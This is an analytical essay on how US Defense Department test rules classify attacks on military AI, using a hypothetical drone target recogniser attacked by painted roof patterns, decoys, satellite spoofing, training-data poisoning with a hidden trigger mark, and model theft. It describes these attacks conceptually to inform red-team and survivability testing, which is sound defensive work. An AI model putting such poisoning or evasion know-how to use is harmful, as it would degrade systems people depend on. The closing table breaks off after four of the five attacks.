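# Whether attacks on military AI should be tested as cyber threats or as part of operational effectiveness

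## What counts as an attack on military AI, and how does the Pentagon test weapons?

Adversarial machine learning is the study and practice of deliberately making a machine-learning system fail, through its inputs, its training data or access to the model. It began as a research topic in computer science but is now a practical concern for armed forces, which are building machine learning into aircraft, ground vehicles and software that helps officers make decisions. Their opponents have good reason to interfere with these systems.

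The US Defense Department, which some official documents have called the Department of War since late 2025, tests its weapons before it buys them in quantity. It has separate procedures for testing them against cyberattack, against electronic warfare, and against gunfire and missiles, and for testing whether troops can do their job with the equipment. An attack on AI can fall under more than one of these procedures. For example, an odd pattern on a truck's roof can defeat a computer program without anyone tampering with a computer. Testers then have to decide whether to treat the pattern as a cyber threat, which brings in one set of teams and rules, or as part of operational effectiveness, which is how well a system accomplishes its mission when typical troops use it in realistic conditions.

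### One aircraft, five attacks

Suppose a small uncrewed aircraft navigates by satellite and carries a camera. The camera sends images to a target recogniser, a model trained on labelled pictures to pick out military vehicles. When the recogniser marks a vehicle, a soldier on the ground looks at the image and the position and decides what to do.

An enemy can paint a pattern on a truck's roof that makes the recogniser miss the truck or label it as something harmless, even though a person looking at the same picture would see a truck. Specialists call this evasion, which means shaping an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. A decoy, such as an inflatable tank in a field, is meant to be detected. The recogniser marks it as a tank, and a soldier may well make the same mistake.

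Spoofing means feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real. For example, an enemy transmitter can imitate navigation satellites so that an aircraft's receiver computes the wrong position. The recogniser still identifies a truck correctly, but the truck is given the coordinates of a farmhouse. This attack would work just as well on an aircraft with no AI on board.

Data poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from or the data engineers use to validate it, and it happens long before take-off. For example, someone with access to the training images could add pictures of trucks that carry a small orange mark and label them as empty road. The finished model would perform normally except that it would mistake trucks with the mark for empty road. The enemy may also copy the model, for instance by recovering it from a crashed aircraft. The theft doesn't affect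 the aircraft's performance, but it lets the enemy test hundreds of paint patterns on a private copy.

Decoys and false navigation signals do not depend on machine learning. The other three attacks come from the research literature. DARPA's *SABER*, a program page from the Defense Department's advanced research agency, traces that literature to 2014, when researchers showed they could manipulate an AI system by controlling its input. Later work confirmed the risks of poisoning, model stealing and "adversarial patches", the printed or painted patterns in the example, but mostly in simulation or in physical settings far more controlled than a battlefield.

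It was therefore uncertain how well such attacks would work in war when DARPA launched the program. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the program manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said there was no well-developed way to assess fielded AI systems for these weaknesses. Bastian was announcing a program to fill that gap, so he had some reason to make it sound large. DARPA planned to spend 24 months building a model AI red team, a group that imitates an enemy, and to have it test autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. In its solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the agency sought tools for this single team from physical manufacturing and printing, adversarial AI, cyber and electronic warfare.

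The real test aircraft is a harder target than the imaginary one. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), it carries a thermal camera as well as a colour one, and the red team has to consider effects on multiple sensors. Paint that works in visible light may do nothing to hide an engine's heat. The same document touches on the dispute over labels. A prospective bidder asked whether offensive cyber specialists could compete alone or needed "non-cyber adversarial expertise", and gave physical adversarial objects as an example. DARPA replied that the specialists would be competitive alone, since it would combine the winning teams. The bidder assumed that a painted panel is not a cyber matter, and DARPA did not dispute this. DARPA had no need to settle the question because it was buying all the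 skills together, but a test organisation with separate teams and budgets has to choose how to classify such attacks.

### Developmental, operational and live fire testing

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), from the audit office of the US Congress, distinguishes three main kinds of test. Contractors and government engineers carry out developmental testing to get feedback on a design before initial production or deployment. The government alone carries out operational testing, before full-rate production, to find out how the system performs in realistic conditions. The government also runs live fire testing to examine how a system configured for combat stands up to attack and, if it is a weapon, what it does to its target.

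Developmental testers of the example aircraft might count how many vehicles its recogniser finds in pictures it has not processed before. Operational testers would have an ordinary unit use the aircraft to search for vehicles whose crews are trying to stay hidden. DoD's instruction *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires operational tests to use typical military users and equipment representative of what the services will field. The manufacturer's staff may take part only in the roles they would have in a real deployment.

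The name "live fire" is now misleading, because the instruction defines it as firing threats at a system, and those threats may be "non-kinetic". Non-kinetic threats include cyberattacks, electromagnetic weapons such as lasers and high-power microwaves, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. A hostile command sent over a data link can therefore count as a live fire threat. The department groups all this under full spectrum survivability testing. DoD's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), manual 5000.99, sets out the procedure, and its list of threats ends with a catch-all entry that mentions "AI-based threats". DoD (2024) also issued manual 5000.101, on the operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

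AI fits this sequence of tests badly. The Air Force has traditionally kept developmental and operational testing of aircraft separate, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). Engineers check safety of flight and the contract's specifications. Operational testers then examine tactics and the mission, and a failure sends the aircraft back to the engineers. But developers retrain a recogniser whenever conditions in the field drift away from the training pictures, and the retrained model may be vulnerable to a paint pattern that the previous one handled well. The National Academies' committee concluded that such a strictly divided process, designed for other weapons, fails when the Air Force applies it to AI. DoD calls for "more dynamic" follow-on testing of AI-enabled systems and of systems whose threats change quickly. But it exempts two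 fast routes to the field from follow-on testing, the urgent capability route and the middle tier of acquisition, a streamlined track for prototypes and rapid purchases. A small uncrewed aircraft is a likely candidate for either route.

Oversight is divided the same way as the tests. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (the "operational test office" from here on) oversees operational and live fire testing and, by law, approves the operational test plans of major programs. An operational test agency in each military department, rather than the operational test office, runs the tests. Each agency reports to its service chief, so it is outside the program whose product it judges.

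In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the operational test office to drop functions that no statute required and to cut civilian staff. It lost nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO reviewed the reorganisation in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) and concluded that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of oversight. The limits are clearest among middle-tier programs, which are on a fast track to fielding. The office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of these programs, but as of February 2026 it had 15 of roughly 110 on its oversight list, according to Scanlon's *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By August 2026 it had also removed all its public reports from its website, according to Terrill's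 *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The example aircraft could easily reach troops without any review by the office, whether attacks on its AI are classed as cyber threats or as part of operational effectiveness.

### Effectiveness, suitability, survivability and lethality

Operational and live fire tests lead to verdicts in four terms, all of which DoD defines in the glossary of its instruction.

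Operational effectiveness is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions in contested, congested and constrained conditions. Testers judge the whole unit, including its people, so the unit may still be effective if the recogniser misses a painted truck but the soldier watching the video spots it. "Contested" covers anything an enemy does to disrupt, deny or deceive, so an effectiveness test without enemy opposition doesn't meet the definition.

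Suitability covers whether a system is reliable, available, maintainable, and safe in the field, and whether its operators are able to use it. An attack can affect suitability indirectly. Suppose the poisoned pictures are discovered after delivery, and fixing the problem takes a month of retraining the model at the contractor's plant. The aircraft works as well as it did the day before the discovery, but nobody can use it until the retraining is finished.

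Survivability is the degree to which a system and its users can survive an engagement by a threat and then resume the mission. The department divides it into susceptibility (whether the enemy can find and engage the system), vulnerability (what happens after a hit) and recoverability. If spoofing makes the aircraft fly into a hillside, that is clearly a survivability failure. Lethality is what an offensive weapon does to its target, including collateral damage. The example aircraft carries no weapon, but if it passes coordinates to a gun, the same spoofing could send a shell into the farmhouse, and the people assessing the gun would have to account for that.

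The terms effectiveness, suitability, survivability and lethality overlap by design. The department's definition of effectiveness takes survivability and lethality into "equal consideration", and survivability includes the effect of an attack on effectiveness and suitability. An attack on AI may therefore fall under more than one of the four.

### The two stages of operational cyber testing

The operational test agencies test for cyber threats in two stages, a "cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment" and an "adversarial assessment". The operational test office set out this procedure in an April 2018 memorandum, which DoD has since incorporated into manual 5000.99. OPTEVFOR, the Navy's test agency, uses the same two stages in its *Cyber Handbook* (2025).

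In the cooperative assessment, testers look for vulnerabilities with the program's help. They have access to documents, accounts and engineers, and don't need to hide. They try to find as many weaknesses as possible while there is still time to fix them, and to learn enough about the system to plan a realistic attack. DoD counts penetration tests, exploitation tests, and tests of controlled damage and recovery as cooperative work. In the example, the testers might discover that the maintenance laptop will load any recogniser model onto the aircraft without checking where the file came from.

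In the adversarial assessment, a team acts as the enemy while a unit carries out its mission with its usual operators and the cyber defenders who would normally watch the network. The assessment has to show how flaws affect the mission, whereas a cooperative assessment can end with a list of flaws. For cyber threats, a cyber red team plays the enemy, and it must be qualified under Defense Department rules to imitate a hostile cyber force. The red team might use the laptop to swap in a model that ignores trucks. The testers would then watch whether anyone notices that the aircraft has stopped finding things, whether the defenders can restore the right model, and whether the unit finds the convoy in time. The department sorts such observations under "prevent", "mitigate" and "recover".

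The department expects programs to repeat cooperative testing for each acquisition decision, but whether they repeat adversarial events depends on the acquisition route. In the Navy's process, a scoring board reviews the cyber survivability data after testing, and the agency delivers the test data to the operational test office.

DoW's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual that took effect that February, tells programs to use cooperative and adversarial methods during development too, sometimes in one combined event that testers call "purple team testing". The manual also makes clear that this earlier work does not replace the operational or the full spectrum survivability tests.

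### Where cyber results end up

Under Pentagon rules, cyber test results count toward the judgment of whether a weapon works. DoD requires the operational test agencies to evaluate how survivability, including cyber survivability, affects effectiveness and suitability. DoW requires the services to ensure that cyber planning and data from development inform the evaluations of survivability, effectiveness and suitability. If a red team swaps the model and the unit misses a convoy as a result, the miss counts against effectiveness, just as it would if painted roofs had hidden the convoy.

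This makes the argument over labels somewhat less important, since calling a painted pattern a cyber threat would not remove it from the effectiveness verdict. The label's effects are mostly practical. It can decide which working group plans the test, whether a qualified cyber red team has to carry it out or a range crew with paint and plywood is enough, whose budget covers it, and whose report includes the result. Much therefore depends on how military doctrine defines cyberspace and electromagnetic attack, and those definitions were not written with image recognisers in mind.

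Suppose the aircraft flies over the painted convoy, reports an empty road and returns undamaged. The unit has failed its mission, so effectiveness suffers. It is less clear whether survivability also suffers, because the department's definition refers to what happens after "an engagement" by a threat, and paint on a parked truck may not count as one.

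## Where do the Pentagon's own test rules put attacks on AI?

Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024 for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, puts attacks on AI under live fire testing. It requires survivability and lethality testing to include evasion, data poisoning and other attacks on AI. In the painted convoy example, testers therefore have to try evasion on the aircraft's recogniser, whether or not paint on a parked truck counts as "an engagement" by a threat.

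This places the attacks under survivability, but it leaves open whether they are cyber threats, since cyber is only one part of survivability testing. Other paragraphs of the same manual treat attacks on AI as a question of model performance, security, or conditions in the field. The department's manuals on survivability and cyber testing use still other terms, so the label a planner chooses can depend on which document they read first.

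### The manual on AI-enabled systems

Paragraph 3.1.b, on test methods, gives four examples of what testers should measure in a model: accuracy, precision, recall and "robustness against adversarial inputs". Precision is the share of the model's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of real positives that the model finds. Suppose the aircraft flies over 100 trucks with bare roofs. The recogniser marks 96 objects as trucks, and 90 of them are trucks, so its precision is 90/96, or about 0.94, and its recall is 90/100, or 0.90. The crews then paint their roofs, and the recogniser finds only 40 of the trucks. Recall falls to 0.40, and the loss of 0.50 is a simple measure of the model's weakness against that pattern. Engineers can run this test with a set of pictures, without knowing how to break into a network.

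Programs may still skip testing their models against adversarial attacks. Each program must write a test master plan or strategy that includes model metrics "such as accuracy, precision, and recall". Robustness is not on that list, although programs should derive further metrics to suit their missions. Under a separate paragraph, model testing "may include" performance under adversarial attack. A program manager short of time could report recall on trucks with bare roofs, leave out attacks, and cite both paragraphs in defence.

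Program managers must also have a strategy to limit the harm that input data from the field could do to the model's behaviour. This requirement does not mention evasion by name, but it covers it, because mud on a roof and a hostile pattern on a roof both reach the model as input data, regardless of the enemy's intention.

Paragraph 3.3.a covers the verdicts on effectiveness and suitability. It requires the operational test agencies to consider security, and its example, "minimizing vulnerabilities in contested cyberspace", comes from cyber testing. The agencies must also consider whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it, which would include a soldier who finds a road suspiciously empty. The security example does not limit the rule, but a planner who knew only this paragraph could reasonably assume that securing an AI system means keeping intruders out of it.

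Paragraph 3.4, on live fire testing, has the clearest wording. Survivability and lethality testing of AI-enabled systems "must" include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Testers must also consider the larger attack surface that comes with AI (the places where an enemy could get at the system). The department names the data, the model and the sensing capabilities as parts of it. Cameras are sensing capabilities, so the attack surface extends beyond the aircraft's computers and data links.

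The list is hard to apply because "counter-AI techniques" could be a general name for the other four items or a separate, fifth item, and the manual's glossary doesn't define it. If it is a general name, the duty covers only four kinds of attack, but a separate item could extend the duty to decoys and anything else an enemy thinks of.

Two of the other terms have definitions that do not describe attacks. The department defines interrogation as questioning or querying an AI system to obtain "information, insights, or responses", which is what every user does. It defines extraction as retrieving information or features from data "using AI techniques". Under this definition, the recogniser performs extraction on every picture it processes. Researchers on adversarial machine learning use the word to mean copying a model, for instance by sending it many queries and training an imitation on the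 answers. The manual's drafters almost certainly meant the hostile kind, since the word appears in a list with poisoning and evasion, but a contractor could cite the glossary to avoid a test for model theft.

The definition of evasion is more useful. It covers any deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system in order to get around its intended function or produce inaccurate results, so the attacker does not have to touch a computer. A painted roof clearly fits. An inflatable tank fits if the enemy put it there to fool the recogniser, but is doubtful if the enemy meant to fool only human observers.

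In the same glossary, data poisoning also covers tampering with test data, which can get a bad model approved. The manual offers some protection by having testers keep an independent dataset that has no pictures in common with the training data and is not shared with the developers.

Poisoning comes up again in paragraph 4.1.b, on operational and live fire test plans. Both kinds of plan must account for features of a realistic environment that could push a system outside its expected limits, such as "inadvertent or malicious data poisoning" and hallucinations. Poisoning here is a hazard of the environment, whether or not an attacker causes it. Operational testers cannot leave it to the live fire organisations, because their own plans must identify test cases for such hazards.

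None of these paragraphs assigns attacks on AI to cyber testers, and only paragraph 3.3.a mentions cyberspace. Paragraph 3.4 deserves the most weight because it names the most attacks and requires testing for them, though the operational test office can approve exceptions for systems on its oversight list.

### Generative AI and reinforcement learning

These duties apply to a limited set of systems, because the department wrote the manual mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the aircraft's recogniser does. It excluded generative AI, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards) and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. The manual therefore does not require anyone to try evasion or poisoning on a language-model assistant that drafts intelligence summaries for a headquarters, or on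 a drone that learned to dogfight through reinforcement learning in a simulator.

The exclusion of generative AI is not entirely consistent, because test plans must still account for hallucinations, a typical fault of generative AI. The glossary defines a hallucination as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. These references may be left over from an earlier draft with a wider scope.

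The excluded systems still come under the department's manual on full spectrum survivability, which applies to the systems the department acquires whether or not they contain AI. But the explicit list of attacks on AI that testers must include does not apply to them.

### Threat categories in the survivability manual

For procedures, paragraph 3.4 refers testers to Department of Defense manual 5000.99, which took effect on the same day as the AI manual. It sorts threats into five categories:

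- kinetic threats, such as gunfire and missiles
- cyber threats
- threats in the electromagnetic spectrum, including directed energy weapons
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- other relevant threats and targets, including "AI-based threats" and data storage targets

The false satellite signal in the example is a radio transmission, so it clearly fits the spectrum category, but the painted roof has no obvious category. "AI-based threats" most naturally means threats that use AI, such as a swarm of drones that picks its own targets, and painting a roof doesn't use AI. The *2025 Annual Report* from DOT&E, the operational test office, similarly describes a need to emulate "threat systems enabled by" AI and other emerging technologies.

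The AI manual refers to "counter-AI techniques" and the survivability manual to "AI-based threats". The same director approved both manuals, so the simplest explanation is that the phrases mean different things. If so, the AI manual requires testers to include attacks for which the survivability manual has no separate category. But the survivability manual does not define "AI-based threats", and its drafters may have used the phrase loosely and meant to include attacks on AI.

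By contrast, an appendix to the survivability manual groups attacks on AI mainly with cyber threats. Planners use its table of "evolving attack surface elements" when they assess what non-kinetic threats could do to a system. The row on AI, machine learning and big data directs them to "consider adversarial AI/data attacks (e.g., data poisoning)" and the system's susceptibility to altered analytics. Most of the other rows concern computer security, such as cloud services, network interfaces and software factories, and the row on the electromagnetic spectrum is about cyberattacks that travel through it.

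The table therefore suggests that its drafters thought of attacks on AI as a cyber matter. A briefing by the operational test office supports this reading, because it lists adversarial and counter-AI as examples under cyber survivability and attack surfaces. The requirement in the AI row is also weaker than those in most other rows, since planners must "evaluate" supply chains and network interfaces but need only "consider" attacks on AI.

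The missing category becomes a problem when someone has to write the test plan. The department may require a separate plan for each threat category, and it sets out what the plans should contain for kinetic, cyber, spectrum, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It has no such instructions for attacks on AI. A planner who has to test an attack that uses a painted roof could try the cyber instructions, which call for a statement of the attacker's initial access. One option, no physical or logical access, fits this attack well. But the planner would also have to describe vulnerability scans, a software bill of materials (a list of a program's components) and how the team will capture the attacker's logs, little of which applies to a painted roof. The spectrum instructions cover antennas, interference and jamming, and the kinetic ones cover shots, shock and controlled damage.

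The planning groups have the same gap. The working group for live fire testing should include experts in AI-based threats, but the department suggests no sub-group for those threats. Its suggested sub-groups cover cyber, spectrum, kinetic, and chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear effects.

The survivability manual covers enemy concealment under lethality. Plans for testing an offensive weapon must evaluate how the enemy's countermeasures, defences and tactics reduce the weapon's effect. Testers then have to assess the enemy's "signature management", or control of how visible something is to sensors. Painting a roof to hide a truck from a recogniser is a form of signature management. If the department armed the example aircraft with a missile that relied on the recogniser, the painted roof would belong in the missile's lethality test. Because the aircraft is unarmed, the painted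 roof has to go under some other heading. The manual's references to decoys don't cover it, because they concern only decoys that American systems use to protect themselves.

Operational testers can bring the results together. They must use known and newly discovered vulnerabilities to try to degrade critical functions while users carry out missions. If live fire testers find in a laboratory that a certain pattern hides trucks, operational testers have good reason to paint it on real trucks and send a unit to look for them. They could jam the aircraft's data link at the same time, since the department also wants evaluations of coordinated attacks.

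### AI in the 2026 cyber manual

Department of War manual 5000.103, the February 2026 manual on cyber developmental testing, covers more systems than the AI manual but fewer kinds of attack. It applies to everything from research prototypes to systems already in service, with no exception for generative AI or reinforcement learning. An appendix adapts the survivability manual's table of attack surface elements. The AI row now mentions deep learning, natural language processing and robotics, so language models are clearly in scope. For AI, the manual directs planners to consider poisoning of training data and model parameters, altered analytics "and other attacks", and "model extraction attacks".

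The row does not list evasion. A planner could stretch "other attacks" to cover it, but the manual never mentions adversarial inputs or patterns that fool a camera. The omission may be deliberate. Someone who poisons data or copies a model usually has to get hold of files, or at least send queries to a computer, and cyber testers know how to imitate that. Evasion can work without such access, as when a painted roof fools the camera on an aircraft the enemy has never touched. But the manual gives no reason for the omission, and an oversight is just as likely.

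The cyber manual is more precise than the AI manual about the attacks it does name. Its term "model extraction attacks" clearly refers to theft of the model. The cyber manual also defines data poisoning as "deliberate and malicious" contamination of data, so accidental contamination, which operational test plans must account for, does not count as poisoning during development.

The manual gives little instruction on how to test for these attacks. It lists 26 types of cyber test, from penetration testing to bug bounties, and none is specific to AI, though some could be adapted. Supply chain testing might show how an enemy could slip pictures into the training set. In threat hunting, testers search a system's software and development pipelines for undiscovered threats. The department suggests using automated fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of random or unexpected inputs,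 to set off hidden triggers. The small orange mark on the poisoned trucks is such a trigger, but random inputs would be a slow way to discover that a recogniser ignores trucks with orange marks.

The manual also allows concurrent testing, in which a cyber team attacks a system while other testers measure its ordinary performance. A program could use such an event to fly the aircraft over painted trucks while the cyber team attacks its data link. This would include evasion in a cyber test without requiring the program to classify the paint as a cyber threat.

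If a program does none of this, the omission of evasion can delay the discovery of problems. A program might leave attacks on AI to its cyber working group, which includes experts in AI technologies "as appropriate". The group may examine poisoning and model theft while the design can still change, but never raise evasion. The program will then first encounter hostile patterns in live fire testing, unless the engineers who test the recogniser's performance have already tried them.

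The cyber manual gives the group little help in finding the relevant rules. It cites the statutes behind full spectrum survivability evaluations, but its references include neither the survivability manual nor the AI manual.

### Guidebooks and the planned appendix on AI

Guidebooks rank below the manuals. In a webinar on one guidebook, Department of Defense (2025) officials explained that instructions and manuals set out what the department requires, while guidebooks set out how to do it. A guidebook would therefore be the natural place for a method of testing AI against painted roofs or poisoned data.

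The Pentagon's cyber guidebook has little on attacks on AI. The third version, which the developmental test office published in June 2025, has eight chapters and 13 appendices, but its planning checklist contains only one question about AI. The office planned a fuller treatment. A July 2025 presentation by its deputy director for cybersecurity and interoperability, *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025), listed an online Appendix M on cyber developmental testing of AI-enabled systems, scheduled for August.

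It is unclear whether the office ever published the appendix. The February 2026 cyber manual does not cite it. The Department of War's *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, the office's web page on cyber testing, described the test process at some length as of May 2026 without mentioning AI. The appendix's title shows that the office regarded cyber testing of AI-enabled systems as a separate subject, but not that it counted evasion as a cyber attack, since an appendix with that title could deal entirely with protecting training data and servers.

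The worked example in the same presentation gives an idea of what cyber testers usually look for. Standard described an imaginary system for managing emergency vehicles. In one finding, an attacker disables the connection that carries navigation data, possibly through a gateway's network port, and dispatchers can no longer see where the vehicles are. The list of likely enemy techniques includes "spoofing", but the term there refers to forged network traffic. An enemy could also leave dispatchers without reliable positions by transmitting false satellite signals, which would not require access to the port.

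The Department of Defense's (2025) guidebook on autonomous systems instead lists adversarial testing among its methods for planning and carrying out tests, alongside continuous testing and runtime assurance. Runtime assurance means monitoring a system as it operates so that a safeguard can step in. Adversarial testing is here a general method, not tied to one category of threat, that both a cyber team and engineers working with printed patterns could use. A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), presents developmental testing as a continuum, which suits models that developers keep retraining.

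Autonomous weapons are also subject to directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Where the directive applies, the AI manual requires operational and live fire test plans to satisfy it. The directive requires an autonomous weapon to function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. This requirement is close to the definition of operational effectiveness, and it applies whether the countermeasure comes over a network or is made with paint. The unarmed example aircraft falls outside the directive, though a version with a missile might not.

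The DoD chief information officer's guide to managing the cybersecurity risks of AI has a table that matches risks and attack vectors in the design and development of AI to mitigations. It also has a chapter on authorisation, the formal approval to operate a system. Some attacks on AI are therefore a cybersecurity matter for the officials who grant that approval, however testers classify them. The approval depends on whether the security risk is acceptable, so an aircraft could be approved and still be poor at finding trucks.

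### From separate memoranda to a single manual

The survivability manual's broad categories are fairly new. Before December 2024, the operational test office covered many of these subjects in four separate memoranda. The first, from October 1999, dealt with electromagnetic effects and spectrum management, and the second, from January 2015, dealt with cyber attacks that could cause economic losses, such as fraud. The third was the April 2018 memorandum on cyber testing, and the fourth, from October 2018, dealt with cloud services. AI does not appear in any of the titles.

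In June 2023 the Pentagon still planned to keep cyber and spectrum testing apart. At a joint webinar of the developmental and operational test offices, officials presented plans for one manual on cyber, provisionally numbered 5000.XC, and another on the "complex electromagnetic spectrum environment", provisionally numbered 5000.XD (Department of Defense, 2023). An attack such as a painted roof would have fitted neither manual, because it involves neither an intrusion nor a hostile radio signal.

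With Manual 5000.99, the operational test office cancelled all four memoranda and put cyber and spectrum threats in one document with all the other threats. This improved the guidance on attacks on AI, because the manual has a category for threats that fit nowhere else and lets planners consider several kinds of attack at once. But it still has separate instructions for each category, and choosing among them is still difficult.

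Developmental testing, by contrast, has a manual devoted to cyber, 5000.103. The draft was awaiting the under secretary's signature in July 2025, and Emil Michael approved it the following February. Operational and live fire testing use a manual that covers all threats. The two manuals also rest on different instructions, 5000.89 from 2020 and 5000.98 from 2024. A chart in the 2025 webinar on the AI guidebook includes a "Future 5000.DT", apparently a new instruction for developmental testing. It could bring the two sets of rules closer together or make the division permanent.

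None of the three manuals has an expiry date, so each stays in force until the department cancels or replaces it. The cyber manual is the newest, and the department's web page still used its provisional number, 5000.UY, in May 2026. The operational test office issued the AI and survivability manuals before its staff cuts of May 2025, and it is unclear whether the department has amended either since. The AI manual provides for an update once procedures for generative AI and reinforcement learning mature, but it does not set a date or name anyone to decide when they have matured.

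## What makes an attack a cyberattack?

In US military doctrine, a cyberattack has to take place in cyberspace. Slipping false pictures into the training files of an aircraft's image recogniser meets that condition, but painting a truck's roof to fool the recogniser probably doesn't, even though the paint has its effect inside the aircraft's computer. Computer security specialists usually classify an attack by what it breaks rather than where it happens, and the paint then looks much more like a cyberattack. The test manuals do not specify which approach to use, so planners have to work from definitions written for other purposes.

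### The official definitions

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the Defense Department defines cyberspace as interdependent networks of information technology and the data that reside in them. The definition includes the internet, computer systems, and "embedded processors and controllers". The example aircraft's onboard computer is an embedded processor, so the recogniser, unlike the truck, is in cyberspace, arguably even when the data link is off.

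*Distinguishing Electromagnetic Attack from Offensive Cyberspace Actions* (Olson, Catudal and colleagues, 2024) collects the related terms from joint and service publications for the Army Cyber Institute at West Point. One Army field manual includes "relevant portions of the electromagnetic spectrum" in cyberspace. The Army presumably meant radio links, but joint doctrine counts visible light as part of the spectrum, so a very literal reader could argue that sunlight reflected off a painted roof travels through cyberspace.

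The definition of a cyberspace attack has changed at least twice since 2015. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, keeps the older versions in its online glossary. In the 2015 wording, under the entry *cyberspace attack*, manipulation counted only if it led to denial, meaning degradation, disruption or destruction. In the 2022 wording, under *Cyber Attack*, that denial had to appear in a physical domain. Joint Publication 3-12, as quoted in Olson and colleagues' glossary, has since dropped the requirement that manipulation lead to denial. An action "in and through cyberspace" is now an attack if it creates either denial or manipulation effects there.

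This change matters for AI because a deceived recogniser keeps running normally and gives a wrong answer, which is more obviously manipulation than denial. Under the current wording, causing that wrong answer counts as a cyberattack if the attacker acted in cyberspace to do it. The change is easy to miss, since the same Army study uses the older wording in its main text.

"Cybersecurity" is a broader term. Department of Defense Instruction 8500.01 defines it as preventing damage to, protecting and restoring computers, communications systems and the information in them. The aim is to ensure availability, integrity, authentication, confidentiality and nonrepudiation (being able to prove who did something). The definition does not specify the route an attack takes, so it could include harm that arrives through a camera. Joint doctrine has a narrower term, "cyberspace security", for actions within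 protected cyberspace that prevent unauthorised access, exploitation or damage.

Electromagnetic attack is the use of electromagnetic energy, directed energy or radar-homing weapons to degrade, neutralise or destroy an enemy's combat capability. A false satellite signal easily fits this definition. Paint transmits nothing, but an older joint definition of electromagnetic deception includes altering, absorbing or reflecting energy to mislead an enemy or its "electromagnetic-dependent weapons". Joint Publication 3-85, the current doctrine on the spectrum, lists decoys and "signature suppressants" among countermeasures against optical and infrared sensors. On the wording alone, a painted roof fits electronic warfare better than cyberattack, but the same reading would make every camouflage net electronic warfare too.

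The U.S. Space Force's *Operations in the Information Environment* (2025) reproduces the definition of military deception, which is deliberately misleading enemy "decision makers" so that they act, or fail to act, in a way that helps the deceiver. A recogniser isn't a decision maker in the ordinary sense, but the soldier who relies on it is. If the paint keeps the recogniser from marking the truck, the soldier never looks at the picture and does nothing, so the paint has deceived the soldier through the recogniser. The definition of tactical deception is easier to apply because it refers to the actions of "adversaries" in general.

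All these terms except cybersecurity come from doctrine, which is advice on how to use military forces. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021), such terms may not suit policy documents about resources or requirements. Test manuals are roughly that kind of document.

Even doctrine writers have trouble defining what counts as a cyberattack. The Army's Cyber Center of Excellence asked Olson and colleagues how to tell electromagnetic attacks from offensive cyber operations, because the label can determine funding, responsibility and authority. They concluded that a clean separation was infeasible and recommended keeping the overlap, which gives commanders more options because they can act under whichever authority applies. Test planners benefit less from the overlap because they have a fixed budget and must decide which team will do the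 testing.

### Four possible tests

A planner could decide whether an attack is a cyberattack based on the path it takes, the access the attacker needs, the system property it breaks, or its effect on the mission.

Under the path test, which follows from joint doctrine, an attack through a network or stored files is cyber, an attack by radio signal is electromagnetic, and an attack through the visible scene is neither. The test is easy to apply, but it can separate attacks that work in much the same way. For example, the computer scientist Yoshi Kohno has encoded DNA that hacks the machine sequencing it. The DNA reaches the machine as a physical sample but compromises the computer as malicious software would. In Quartz's *A legal question for the AI age*, the law professor Ryan Calo argues that this could count as hacking under US law.

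In earlier studies, the Army tried other versions of the path test, which counted the devices an attack passed through or checked whether it executed code on the target. Olson and colleagues found that these measures needed more and more exceptions. They also considered executable code irrelevant, because a processor makes no basic distinction between code and data. A hostile paint pattern, for example, adds no code to the recogniser but still controls what the recogniser reports.

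Under the access test, an attack is a cyberattack if the attacker has to get into something the defender controls, such as a computer, a data store or a model file. Breaking into a contractor's data centre meets the test, while painting a roof to fool the model does not. Other cases are less clear. If developers download training pictures from public websites, an enemy can poison the pictures without getting into anything the defender controls. An enemy who recovers a crashed aircraft has complete access to its model without touching a network.

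Under the property test, an attack is a cyberattack if it damages one of the three standard properties of computer security: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody corrupts the information) and availability (the system works when people need it). Paint that makes a recogniser label a truck as "empty road" damages the integrity of the recogniser's output. This test is too broad, because almost any successful trick makes some piece of information wrong.

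The mission test is whether the unit can still do its job. It can identify the results that belong in a verdict on operational effectiveness, but it cannot separate cyberattacks from other attacks, since breaking into a computer system and applying paint can both hide the same convoy.

The table applies the tests to the five attacks on the example aircraft. A "yes" under path, access or property points towards cyber testing.

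| Attack | Path | Access | Property broken | Effect on the mission | Where the tests disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painted roof | No: visible scene | No: the enemy owns the truck | Yes: integrity of the recogniser's output | The unit misses the convoy | Property points to cyber; path and access do not |
| Inflatable tank | No: visible scene | No: the enemy owns the decoy | Unclear: the output is wrong, but a person might make the same mistake | The unit wastes time on a dummy | Only the property test leaves room for a cyber label |
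| False satellite signal | No: spectrum | No: the receiver accepts open broadcasts | Yes: integrity of the position | The unit gets the wrong coordinates | Property points to cyber; path and access do not |
| Poisoned training pictures | Partly: files first, then a mark in the visible scene | Usually: the training data | Yes: integrity of the model | The unit misses marked trucks | Path is mixed; access depends on where the pictures came from |
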